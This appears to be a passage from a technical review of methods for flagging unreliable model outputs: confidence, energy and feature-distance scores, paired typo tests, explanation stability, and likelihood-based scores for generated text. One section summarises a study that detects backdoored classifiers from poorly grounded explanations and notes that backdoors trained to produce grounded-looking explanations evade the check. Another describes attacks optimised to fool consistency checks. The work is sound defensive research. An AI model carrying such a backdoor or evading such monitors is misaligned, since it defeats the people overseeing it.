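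The remaining experiments all use images, and their figures may not carry over to text. One advantage of images is that an experimenter can paint out an added object and run the model on the same picture without it.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, used 478 medical images. Some were photographs of skin lesions with a ruler in the frame, and the others were breast ultrasound scans with annotations. They trained classifiers only on images without rulers or annotations. For each test image that had one, they made a second version by covering it with pixels from elsewhere in the image.

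Using confidence scores to catch strange objects assumes that such objects make the model less certain. Anthony and Kamnitsas show individual images in which the ruler made the model more confident. The model diagnosed one image correctly only with the ruler in the picture, and misdiagnosed another only with the ruler there. They suggest that an object can happen to resemble a pattern that the model associates with one of the diagnoses. The object then raises the largest logit and widens its margin over the others, so MSP and energy both move further toward accepting the image.

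A few images can't show how common this is, but the researchers also evaluated 16 scores on the whole collection, separately for shift detection and error detection. These AUROCs are for ResNet-18, one of their two networks.

| Score | Rulers: shift | Rulers: error | Annotations: shift | Annotations: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
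| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

MSP could not distinguish images with rulers from images without them, but it was somewhat useful for finding wrong diagnoses. Mahalanobis distance detected the annotations fairly well but was almost useless for finding errors on the same scans, a difference that results on either task alone would not have shown.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also used each score as a filter. Filtering by MSP raised accuracy, but hardly reduced the share of images with added objects. Among the images with objects that passed the filter, a larger share than before filtering had a diagnosis that was right only because of the object. These diagnoses count as successes in an evaluation of error detection. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed more of the altered images, but could lower accuracy. They recommend applying both filters, which rejects more images,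 including some with the right diagnosis.

### Red ink and black ink

The good results for Mahalanobis distance came from tests where the added objects were rulers and annotations. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results depend on what the added object looks like in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They sorted 11,355 images by the colour of the object and compared 40 detection methods on 7 benchmarks. They measured only shift detection.

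The paper reports that an object is easier to detect the more it resembles what the model already knows, contrary to common sense. In a classifier of skin lesions, which are reddish, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The paper's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

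To rule out the possibility that black ink might simply have appeared on easier photographs, the researchers recoloured the colour charts in some of the pictures, turning reddish charts black and others the colour of skin lesions. The pattern persisted for most methods. They also added small squares to chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright. Detection by Mahalanobis distance got about 6% worse as they changed the squares from bright to dark. After they darkened the hearts and retrained the model, detection was instead about 4% worse for bright squares. The model's task therefore affects how well a detector catches the same alterations.

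A likely reason is that Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues found that the colour of the ink tended to move the features in those directions. They used the colour charts to identify the five directions that best separated the colours. When they removed these directions for the ink, the gap between colours shrank for several methods, even though the correction was not fitted to the ink.

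On the real photographs of skin lesions, methods that use hidden features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the ink or colour chart differed in colour from the lesion, while confidence-based methods lost 1.5. This difference can change which family is better. For ink in unlike colours, the reported AUROCs average 0.63 for the 17 feature-based methods and 0.71 for the 13 confidence-based ones. For colour charts in unlike colours, the averages are 0.80 and 0.60, so testing only on charts would have led to choosing the wrong family for ink.

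These averages overstate every method's performance, because each uses the best of the settings tried. For Mahalanobis distance, the choice of layer alone could reverse the effect of colour. Accuracy was also 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black. The classifier therefore mislabelled some of the images that the scores missed, and the AUROCs combine those with images it still labelled correctly.

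### When agreement between runs helps

Kalita and Singh tested consistency checks in 201 evaluations on images. Their main consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation, so it is high when the label and the confidence both stay the same.

On clean images, the consistency check detected errors less well than MSP, the confidence from a single run. For frozen networks, in which only the final layer was trained on the task, the AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for MSP. For networks trained fully on the task, the scores were closer, at 0.904 and 0.920. The extra runs made the check 8 to 15 times slower than MSP on the frozen networks.

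They also looked separately at predictions made with at least 90% confidence, which few studies do. Each run had about 600 such predictions, 15 of them wrong. Label stability detected these errors about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.508. The combined consistency score reached 0.692 and the plain logit margin 0.773. So even among confident predictions, the logit margin was a better guide to errors than whether the label survived small alterations. However, 15 errors per run is a small sample, and these were clean images.

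Consistency did much better against deliberate attacks. These attacks changed each pixel by a tiny amount, in whichever direction pushed the model away from the true label. With changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range, consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for MSP. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked images usually had the higher confidence. With changes of up to 8/255, MSP fell to 0.023, so the attacked images almost always had the higher confidence. On those images, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.875, and a score measuring how far the hidden features moved under small alterations reached 0.888.

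Separating clean from attacked images is shift detection, but here it is almost the same as error detection, because the attack is designed to produce wrong labels and succeeded 98% of the time at 4/255. These results therefore give little evidence about whether the scores catch typos that leave the label correct.

In a more relevant variation on the attack, Kalita and Singh gave the algorithm a second aim, to keep the model's answer stable under the check's own alterations. With enough weight on that aim, only 6% of the attacks at 4/255 still changed the model's answer. The consistency score then had an AUROC of 0.09 for telling attacked images from clean ones, which means attacked images usually scored as more trustworthy. The score failed as a shift detector, but within the attacked images it still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86. Customers don't optimise their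 typos in this way, so the result shows only that this can happen, not that it is usual.

Consistency also detected errors better than the margin under four kinds of ordinary image noise, by 0.05 to 0.11. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence, but it needed labelled examples of similar noise. When trained only on clean images, it beat confidence alone by just 0.009.

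### Combining confidence with unusual features

Confidence and hidden features fail on different inputs, so one can combine them. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) does this to detect errors on shifted images. Its method, CANARY, first removes the directions in which the hidden features vary most, because MSP already captures most of the label information in those directions. In the remaining directions, it then measures the distance to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class, using only examples that the model labelled correctly.

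Next it converts the MSP and the distance into ranks between 0 and 1, by comparing them with correctly labelled validation images, so that a low rank means an unusual value. With s_m for the rank of the MSP and s_r for that of the distance, the final score is

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

The weight w is chosen on clean images and varied from 0.70 to 0.95 between networks.

Whether an input with high confidence and odd features is accepted depends on the weight w. If s_m is 0.9 and s_r is 0.01, then S is −0.33 with w at 0.95, the same as if both ranks were 0.72. With w at 0.70, S is −1.46, the same as if both were 0.23. With a threshold halfway between these scores, the input would be accepted on the network with the higher weight and rejected on the other, whether or not the label was right.

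Shin and Kim compared CANARY with MSP on 385 combinations of five networks and 77 kinds of shift. They plotted the error rate among accepted images against coverage and measured how far the area under that curve exceeded the area for an ideal ranking. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 combinations and was negligibly worse in the other three.

The gains were also small. Averaged over the 77 shifts, the AUROC for error detection rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network with the weakest MSP, and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on one whose MSP was already good. Using features alone was riskier, since Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.423 on the second network, which means it tended to rank wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones.

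Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY misses shifted images that look typical of the wrong class, because both the confidence and the features appear normal. They don't report separate results for the opposite case, where an image has odd features but the classifier labels it correctly and with high confidence. Such images are included in the results only as ones that a good score should accept.

### Right labels inside a pooled figure

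None of these studies reports how often MSP, energy and a feature-based score flag altered texts that the classifier still labels correctly and confidently. That is the result needed for the misspelt message, and the studies come close to it in different ways.

| Study | Job measured | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Shift detection, text | Accuracy on the new texts, beside one AUROC for all of them |
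| Jelenić and colleagues | Shift detection, text | All three types of score on a shift that raised accuracy |
| Anthony and Kamnitsas | Both, images | Images sorted by whether removing the object changed the diagnosis |
| Anthony and colleagues | Shift detection, images | Accuracy for each colour of ink |
| Kalita and Singh | Both, images | Confident predictions on clean images, right against wrong |
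| Shin and Kim | Error detection, images | Shifted images with right labels, counted as ones to accept |

One can still extract something from the pooled figures. In shift detection, AUROC is an average over the altered inputs, so it splits exactly into two parts. If the model labels a share r of the altered inputs correctly, then

AUROC = r × A_right + (1 − r) × A_wrong,

where A_right and A_wrong are the AUROCs for altered inputs with right and wrong labels, each compared with all the familiar inputs.

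For the Yelp reviews in Arora and colleagues' experiment, r was 0.944 and the AUROC of MSP was 0.575. Since A_wrong is between 0 and 1, A_right must be between 0.55 and 0.61. Confidence therefore barely separated the correctly labelled Yelp reviews from film reviews.

Scores can sometimes catch altered inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. In another of their pairs, a classifier was tested on sentences from a different source, and its accuracy fell to 67.5%. MSP detected that shift with an AUROC of 0.787, which puts A_right somewhere between 0.68 and 1. The classifier must therefore have been less confident than usual on many of the texts it labeled correctly.

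For the spelling errors, they report an AUROC of 0.577 but no accuracy. If the classifier was right on 80% of the misspelt texts, A_right could be anywhere from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.72, which would be somewhat useful.

These ranges cover all correct labels, including low-confidence ones. Selecting only confident labels affects the result. If "confident" means above the system's threshold, MSP flags none of the selected inputs by definition. If an evaluator compares only the confident altered texts with all the clean ones, the AUROC of MSP can fall below 0.5 through the selection alone. Energy and Mahalanobis distance can still vary within the confident group, so it is still meaningful to test whether they detect altered texts there.

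An AUROC also doesn't show how many inputs a threshold would catch. BLOOD's AUROC on the Yelp reviews was 0.627. If the scores of familiar and new texts followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted 95% of the film reviews would flag only about 12% of the Yelp reviews.

A direct test would start from pairs of clean and altered texts and keep only those where the model labels both versions correctly with at least 90% confidence. For each score, the evaluator would set a threshold that accepts 95% of the clean versions, then count the altered versions flagged at that threshold.

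## Paired comparisons: what else changes when the label stays the same

Evaluators can use pairs of clean and altered texts to test more than warning scores. They can keep only the pairs in which both texts received the same label, then compare other information about each prediction, such as the words that most influenced the label or the reasons the model wrote down. Evaluators who record only the label will miss any differences in this information.

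The evaluator should decide beforehand what each alteration should change. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) separates changes that preserve the information in a text, which should barely affect the output, from changes to the evidence, which should affect it. A third group, irrelevant additions, tests whether the model is easily distracted. In the customer message, the typos preserve the information, but the missing "not" changes the evidence. The explanation should change too, and it does, because the assistant accurately reports the message it received. If it had still written that yesterday's orders were safe, it would have been right by luck, perhaps because it ignored the second sentence.

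Each text must also be compared with its own altered version. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead measured the average similarity between explanations of different texts with the same label, then repeated this on paraphrased texts. That average can stay the same even if the explanation of every text changes.

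### The most important word

Zhang and colleagues used pairs to test explanations that consist of a text's most important word. To measure a word's importance, they deleted it and ran the model again:

Imp(w) = P(label | text) − P(label | text without w).

If deleting "down" lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.99 to 0.90, the importance of "down" is 0.09. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes n + 1 runs for a text of n words. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the most important word changes.

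The study covered two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and four large language models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The texts were short extracts from film reviews, full-length film reviews and news stories. Each model was tested on 200 texts from each dataset, with 18 alterations per text, which gave 64,800 cases in all. The alterations were swapped or deleted characters, synonyms, deleted or reordered words, and translation into German and back. The large models always gave their most probable output, so random sampling could not cause a flip.

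| Model | Pairs with the same label | Flip rate, all pairs | Flip rate, same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0% | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 7B | 96.1% | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama 8B | 96.3% | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Qwen 14B | 96.8% | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama 70B | 98.5% | 0.083 | 0.075 |

When the label stayed the same, the most important word still changed in nearly half the pairs for BERT and RoBERTa, and in about one in 13 for Llama 70B. When the label changed, the word changed in roughly 55% to 70% of pairs for the large models, judging from the table. So if the label changes, the explanation has probably changed too, but the explanation can also change when the label doesn't.

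Zhang and colleagues, who work at the business software company Workday, report that auditors objected to the older classifiers' explanations because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag, but they give no figures. They also point out that the large models are far bigger than BERT and RoBERTa, so the results can't separate the effect of size from that of design.

### How many flips do the edits force?

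The flip rate depends heavily on the alteration.

| Alteration | BERT and RoBERTa | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Reordered words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms or back-translation | 0.027 to 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.022 |

Rewording hardly ever changed the most important word, so most of the flips came from alterations that damaged the text. Damage to characters is the closest case to typos. If all the alterations count equally, the overall averages imply that it produced flip rates of about 0.6 for the older classifiers and 0.15 for the large models.

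Deleting words forces some flips whatever the model does, because when the most important word is deleted, another has to take its place. Averaged over deletion rates of 5, 10 and 20%, random deletion would remove the most important word about 12% of the time. This could account for more than half of the large models' flip rate of 0.198, but only a small part of the older classifiers' 0.834.

The forced share may be larger than that. The paper describes the flip rate as comparing words, but its formula compares their positions. Deleting an early word moves every later word forward by one, and the formula then counts a flip even if the most important word is the same. Suppose someone deletes k of n words at random, and the most important word is equally likely to be anywhere. The chance that it survives in its old position is

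(n − k)/n × 1/(k + 1).

If 4 of 40 words are deleted, this is 0.18, so the formula would count a flip 82% of the time, close to the 0.834 reported for BERT and RoBERTa.

If Zhang and colleagues did compute the formula, it is unclear why the large models' rate is so low. One possible reason is that the method picks the leftmost word when several are equally important. If a model's confidence stays at 100% whichever word is missing, every word has an importance of zero, so the method picks the first word in both versions and counts the pair as stable. They acknowledge that very confident models could look stable for the wrong reasons, but their check only removes pairs in which the label changed, which leaves the very confident predictions in.

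RoBERTa's perfect score for keeping its label is also hard to believe. It covers 10,800 pairs, including texts that had lost a fifth of their words. In the tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, swapping just two letters changed some labels. A model that gave every text the same label would also have a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues don't rule this out, since they report no accuracy for any model and don't describe training BERT or RoBERTa on these tasks. An unchanged label in their results therefore doesn't show that the label was right or that the model was confident.

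Even a real change in the most important word can mean little. "Down" and "cannot check out" are both good reasons to call the message urgent. If either is missing, the other still supports the label, so each word might have an importance of only 0.003 or 0.004. A typo that reverses their ranking changes the most important word, but the change wouldn't matter to a reader. Zhang and colleagues also compared lists of the five most important words, dividing the number of words two lists share by the number of distinct words across the two. The average was about 0.61 for BERT and RoBERTa, or between three and four shared words out of five, and 0.85 to 0.89 for the large models.

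The results show that this kind of explanation can change while the label stays the same, but the size of the gap between older and newer models is uncertain.

Word importance also wouldn't reveal the false sentence in the running example. The method deletes words, and the assistant's confidence stayed at 99% when "not" was left out. "Not" therefore has close to zero importance for the label "urgent", although the truth of the explanation depends on it.

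### Right answers to altered questions

In *Brittlebench*, a Meta project, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and, unlike Zhang and colleagues, checked whether each answer was right. They damaged words, added characters at both ends, added a persona or emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question. These are the average accuracies of two commercial models under some of the alterations.

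| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Typos | 74.4% | 64.7% |
| Common words dropped | 74.1% | 65.6% |
| Random extra spaces | 72.2% | 69.5% |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Persona added | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| Sentence structure reworded | 78.3% | 68.3% |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it would probably do better with its normal settings. The default setting also gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, whereas only 3 of the 17 words in the customer message are misspelt. The questions nevertheless stayed answerable. A model judge found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost essential information, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of three human experts.

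Romanou and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from hard questions and how much from the way they are worded. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the alteration. The variance of Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first part measures how much average accuracy differs between questions, and the second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers four versions each of two questions. It gets the first question right every time and the second right twice. The average accuracies are 1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. Adding 0.0625 and 0.125 gives 0.1875, the variance of all eight results, and two-thirds of it comes from the wording.

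The wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

A question that the model answers correctly in every version adds nothing to the second part, no matter how much its confidence or reasoning changes. An assistant that labels both the clean and the altered customer messages "urgent" is perfectly robust under this measure. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also acknowledge that the measure misses a change from one wrong answer to another.

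The programming test shows that altered wording can do much more harm when models answer in free text. Damaging words in the instructions cut the share of problems solved by Qwen 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%, and by Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. On the multiple-choice questions, the most harmful word-level alteration lowered each model's score by only about 7.5 percentage points. The programs kept the intended logic but wouldn't run because the models had copied damaged words into them, such as "numbe r" for "number".

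### Reasoning behind answers that stay right

In an appendix to *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues removed the final answers from Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and had GPT-5 grade the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 100. The average score was about 89 on clean questions. It was lower on altered questions, by 2.15 points in their table and 2.61 in the text. Either drop is small, but with more than 120,000 graded answers, it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

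This doesn't establish that the reasoning got worse when the answer stayed right. The average includes answers that became wrong, and wrong answers tended to have lower-quality reasoning. Romanou and colleagues don't report a separate figure for answers that stayed right.

The accuracy figures narrow the possibilities. With written reasoning, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%. If we treat the results as matched pairs, at least 84% of the answers were right both before and after the alteration. If the reasoning behind those answers didn't get worse at all, the grades for the other 16% or fewer would have had to fall by at least 13 points on average to produce the overall drop of 2.15. That is a large loss, but a possible one. The judge also saw the correct answer to each question. It was told to ignore whether the model was right, but it may still have given lower grades to reasoning that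 was heading toward a different answer.

*Catch Me If You Can* (2025) has the same problem. Small reasoning models kept reasonable accuracy on altered mathematics problems but scored only 0.3 to 0.37 for preserving meaning. But these figures include answers that changed.

### When a changed explanation is no worse

A paired comparison can show that the label leaves out some of what the model produced, but someone has to check both explanations against the facts to find out whether the second is worse. For example, "customers cannot pay" and "the payment page is down" are different explanations of the same label, and both are true. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that stable explanations can be consistently misleading.

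A changed explanation also doesn't mean that the model reached its decision differently. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) removed the models' written reasoning to test whether their answers would change. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the answer changed at most 20% of the time. If the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, that reasoning can change even when the model chooses the answer in the same way.

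A model can also change its answer while its reasoning stays much the same, so similar explanations are a poor guide to whether the answers agree. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o changed its reasoning significantly when it changed its answer. In one example, Claude listed the same three facts both times but accepted a misleading suggestion once and rejected it once.

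### Checking the explanation against the input

An explanation can also provide a warning without a second run or any confidence score. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measure how much of the summary comes from the input. They call the score *Groundedness Drift*:

D = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf).

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that also appear in the input. G_tfidf is the summary's greatest similarity to any single clause of the input, with more weight on rarer words. A high D means the summary has little to do with the text. The system flags an input if its score is unusually high compared with clean examples that received the same label. Setting the thresholds took only 256 clean examples.

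Liu and Zou tested whether the score could detect inputs that forced deliberately corrupted models to output a chosen label. On four of five datasets, its AUROC was at least 0.98, and fewer than 2% of the forced labels went undetected. It flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs. On the fifth dataset, of news stories, the score did worse for one of the two models. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.749 for one kind of corruption, and half of the forced labels went undetected. When the corruption also taught this model to write explanations that looked grounded, the AUROC on news was between 0.37 and 0.57, which is little better than chance at best.

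These results concern forced labels, and the false alarms come from ordinary benchmark texts. Liu and Zou didn't test typos or paraphrases that leave the label correct, so the false-alarm rate on those could be higher. They also chose a score that measures shared wording rather than truth, because checking the meaning would require a second model.

Suppose the assistant summarises the customer message as "The payment page is down and yesterday's orders were affected." Leaving aside common words, the summary contains "payment", "page", "yesterday's", "orders" and "affected". All five appear in the clean message, so D is zero, even though the clean message says that the orders were *not* affected. The score counts only words that are in the summary, so leaving out "not" doesn't raise it. In the altered message, a harmless typo stops "payment" from matching, which lowers G_lex to 0.8 and can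 raise D to as much as 0.2.

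## Experiments on generated text: why one confidence number is not enough

A groundedness score compares an explanation's words with the input and uses no probabilities. Most other scores for generated text do use them, because a language model writes by classifying over and over. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system picks one. For an input x, the probability of a whole text y of T tokens is the product

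p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1}).

Each token's probability is a softmax probability, like MSP, so these probabilities can be combined into one confidence score for the text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, argued that unfamiliar inputs do more harm in text generation than in classification. A mistake in one token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up. There are also far more possible wrong outputs, because a model that writes freely can produce any text, while a classifier with two labels has only one wrong label.

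Generated text also causes problems for a single confidence number because many wordings can have the same meaning, and one part of an answer can be right while another is wrong.

### Four answers with two meanings

Suppose a support agent asks the assistant whether yesterday's orders were affected, and the assistant has only the altered customer message as evidence. Its model could give four answers.

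| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 0.4 | Affected |
| "Yes, they were." | 0.3 | Affected |
| "Yesterday's orders were affected." | 0.2 | Affected |
| "No." | 0.1 | Not affected |

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log p.

Using natural logarithms, the four answers contribute 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, for a total entropy of 1.28 nats. Four equally likely answers would give 1.39, so by this measure the model is almost completely uncertain. But the first three answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9. The entropy over the two meanings is only 0.095 + 0.230, or 0.33 nats. The highest probability of any single answer, 0.4, is just as misleading, because it would lead a system with a 50% threshold to abstain.

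### A confident label beside an unchecked explanation

In the running example, the assistant writes a label and then two sentences. The probability of the whole output is

p(label, explanation | message) = p(label | message) × p(explanation | message, label).

The 99% confidence is only the first factor. The second can be high or low regardless of the first, so we can't infer anything about the two sentences from the label's confidence. If the assistant writes the explanation first, the label's probability depends on that explanation, and a false explanation can lead to a label with very high confidence.

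An obvious response is to measure the whole output. The usual figure is the *sequence likelihood*, which Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, define as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

c = exp((1/T) Σ log p_t).

The geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals one divided by the perplexity of the output, can serve as a confidence score. Averaging stops long texts from scoring low merely because they are long. Multiplying the probabilities without averaging would give a score of 0.13 to a text of 200 tokens that each have a probability of 0.99.

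But averaging can also hide the one token that matters. Suppose the label and explanation take 31 tokens. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to the token that decides whether the orders were affected, and 0.99 to each of the other 30. The sequence likelihood is still 0.968. In a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, it would be 0.70. A low token probability is also ambiguous, because the model may only be undecided between two words that state the same fact, such as "customers" and "shoppers".

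The missing "not" may not lower any of these probabilities, because a model that accurately reports the altered message can give every token of the false sentence a high probability.

### Comparing several answers

Two other scores compare several outputs for the same input. Both need some randomness in the choice of tokens, or the outputs would nearly always be identical.

To compute *semantic entropy*, the system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, usually with the help of another model. It then computes the entropy of the groups' shares of the samples. If nine of ten answers say that yesterday's orders were affected and one says they were not, the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, as in the example above.

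*Self-consistency* also starts from several samples, but measures the share of them that agree with the answer the system is about to return. The two scores can diverge because semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, while self-consistency evaluates one answer to it. If the system happened to return "No", the semantic entropy of the ten samples would still be a fairly low 0.33, but the self-consistency of that answer would be only 0.1.

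Grouping is straightforward when answers are short, but a two-sentence explanation can contain several claims. Ten samples might all include the claim that customers cannot pay but be evenly divided about yesterday's orders. If the system groups whole explanations, it finds two groups of five and an entropy of 0.69 nats, which doesn't show which claim caused the disagreement. To identify that claim, the system would have to split the explanations into separate claims and compare those.

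If all the sampled answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose still grouping answers by meaning but scoring the groups with the model's logits. They report that this captures uncertainty in cases where semantic entropy fails.

### Perplexity and unfamiliar sources

Ren and colleagues ran an early test of such scores on texts from new sources. They trained one model to summarise BBC news articles and another to translate English into French, then gave both models texts from elsewhere. Their first score was the perplexity of the model's output, whereas Arora and colleagues used the perplexity of the input.

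Their alternative used hidden features. They averaged the final-layer features over all the tokens of the output and computed the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data. They then subtracted the distance from a broad collection of web text:

relative distance = D²(training data) − D²(general text).

A text with a squared distance of 40 from the training data and 60 from text in general scores 40 − 60 = −20, so it looks more like the training data. An oddity that raises both distances equally doesn't change the score. These are the AUROCs for shift detection, with both scores computed from the output.

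| New inputs | Perplexity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Summarising articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Summarising Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Translating noisy Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.922 |
| Translating legal texts | 0.392 | 0.355 |

Perplexity detected Reddit stories well, but summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have slightly lower perplexity than summaries of the BBC articles. Ren and colleagues often saw a failure that may have contributed to this, in which the model's whole summary of some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like that could easily have low perplexity, although it is useless as a summary. Neither score detected the legal texts, which shared more of their individual words with the translation model's training data than any other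 test set did.

A model trained on BBC articles may still summarise another publisher's articles well, so Ren and colleagues also studied *selective generation*, in which the system returns only outputs predicted to be good. They report that perplexity is a reasonable guide to quality on familiar inputs, but that combining it with a score for unfamiliarity works much better when the inputs differ from the training data.

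Each model in the experiments had one task and a known set of training examples. A general-purpose assistant has no such narrow training set to measure distances from, so its designer would need to choose a reference set, such as past customer messages.

### Spilled energy

The energy score for classifiers uses one set of logits. A language model produces a new set for every token it generates, so the logits can be compared between steps. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, ICLR 2026) bases a score on this comparison.

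The probability of the next token is a ratio:

p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) = p(x_1, …, x_i) / p(x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

The numerator for one token is the denominator for the next, so the model computes the same quantity twice, first as the logit of the chosen token at step i and then as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits at step i + 1. In principle the two numbers should be equal, and *spilled energy* is the gap between them. If the chosen token has a logit of 12 and the logarithm at the next step is 12.3, the gap is 0.3.

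Training doesn't force the two numbers to be equal, because the usual loss doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. Experiments are needed to find out whether the gap is larger for wrong answers.

Minut and colleagues first tested sums of very large numbers, some correct and some off by a random amount. Spilled energy reliably separated the two, even when the error was between 1 and 10. They then measured error detection on nine benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. These are the average AUROCs for four models.

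| Model | Logit of the chosen token | Energy at one step | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.569 | 0.577 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0.546 | 0.629 | 0.732 |
| Mistral | 0.495 | 0.772 | 0.739 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.634 | 0.711 | 0.775 |

The middle column applies the classifier's energy formula to a single step, and comparing two steps did better for three of the four models. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. For Llama 3, spilled energy had an AUROC of 0.9997 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and 0.432 on film reviews. When an answer has several tokens, the table uses the lowest value, a choice that greatly affects the single-step energy results. On one set of questions for the tuned Llama, the lowest value gave an AUROC of 0.976 and the highest gave 0.307.

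A larger difficulty for the customer-message assistant is that someone has to locate the answer within the text. Minut and colleagues prompted the model for a brief answer and scored only the tokens that contained it. Spilled energy is often high at punctuation and at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are reasonable, so scoring the whole text raises false alarms. Locating the answer first reportedly improved the average AUROC by 24%, to 0.733. That implies a score of about 0.59 without this step, or 0.49 if they mean percentage points. Two sentences of explanation contain no single answer to locate. The tests also did not alter the input.

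### Two failures under rules set in advance

Lee and colleagues tested whether a company could base decisions on sequence likelihood. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions whose answers appear word for word in a collection of documents. They set written criteria for success before each experiment, which makes it harder to present a convenient result as the intended one.

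The first experiment used a score that included confidence to choose questions for further training the model. This method failed the criteria for all four models. The second experiment used confidence to choose among the model's own answer, an answer based on retrieved documents, and abstaining. On the one Llama model tested, this did worse than always using retrieval.

Sequence likelihood ranked right answers above wrong ones to some extent, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.81, but its absolute level was far too high. For the Llama model, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 57.5 percentage points. Only 24.1% of answers in the highest-confidence tenth were right, compared with 1.0% in the lowest tenth. A formatting mistake made many of these answers too long, so the exact figures may be off. The lowest token probability, the average entropy and the margin between the top two tokens ranked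 answers about as well as sequence likelihood did.

The failures don't show that the score is worthless, because retrieval left almost no room for it to improve accuracy. In the second experiment, always using retrieval achieved at least 99.3% of the accuracy of a perfect choice between the two kinds of answer. In the first, only one result suggests that the score itself caused the failure. When Lee and colleagues removed confidence from the selection for the Gemma model, the selection went from failing both criteria to passing both.

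Lee and colleagues' results also depend on how they decide whether an answer is correct. Their main rule accepts any answer that contains the recorded one, so "were not affected" would pass if the recorded answer were "affected". Another rule uses token F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that are in the recorded answer with the share of the recorded answer's words that are in the answer. "Orders were not affected" scores 0.86 against "orders were affected", far above the 0.3 they required where they used this rule. An evaluation of error detection can therefore count a false explanation as correct, regardless of the confidence score being tested.

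### Typos in diffusion language models

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) did alter the inputs in *Unsure but Certain*, which studied *diffusion language models*. These models start with a row of hidden positions and fill in the most certain ones first, instead of writing from left to right. Confidence was again a geometric mean, this time of each token's probability when the model filled it in.

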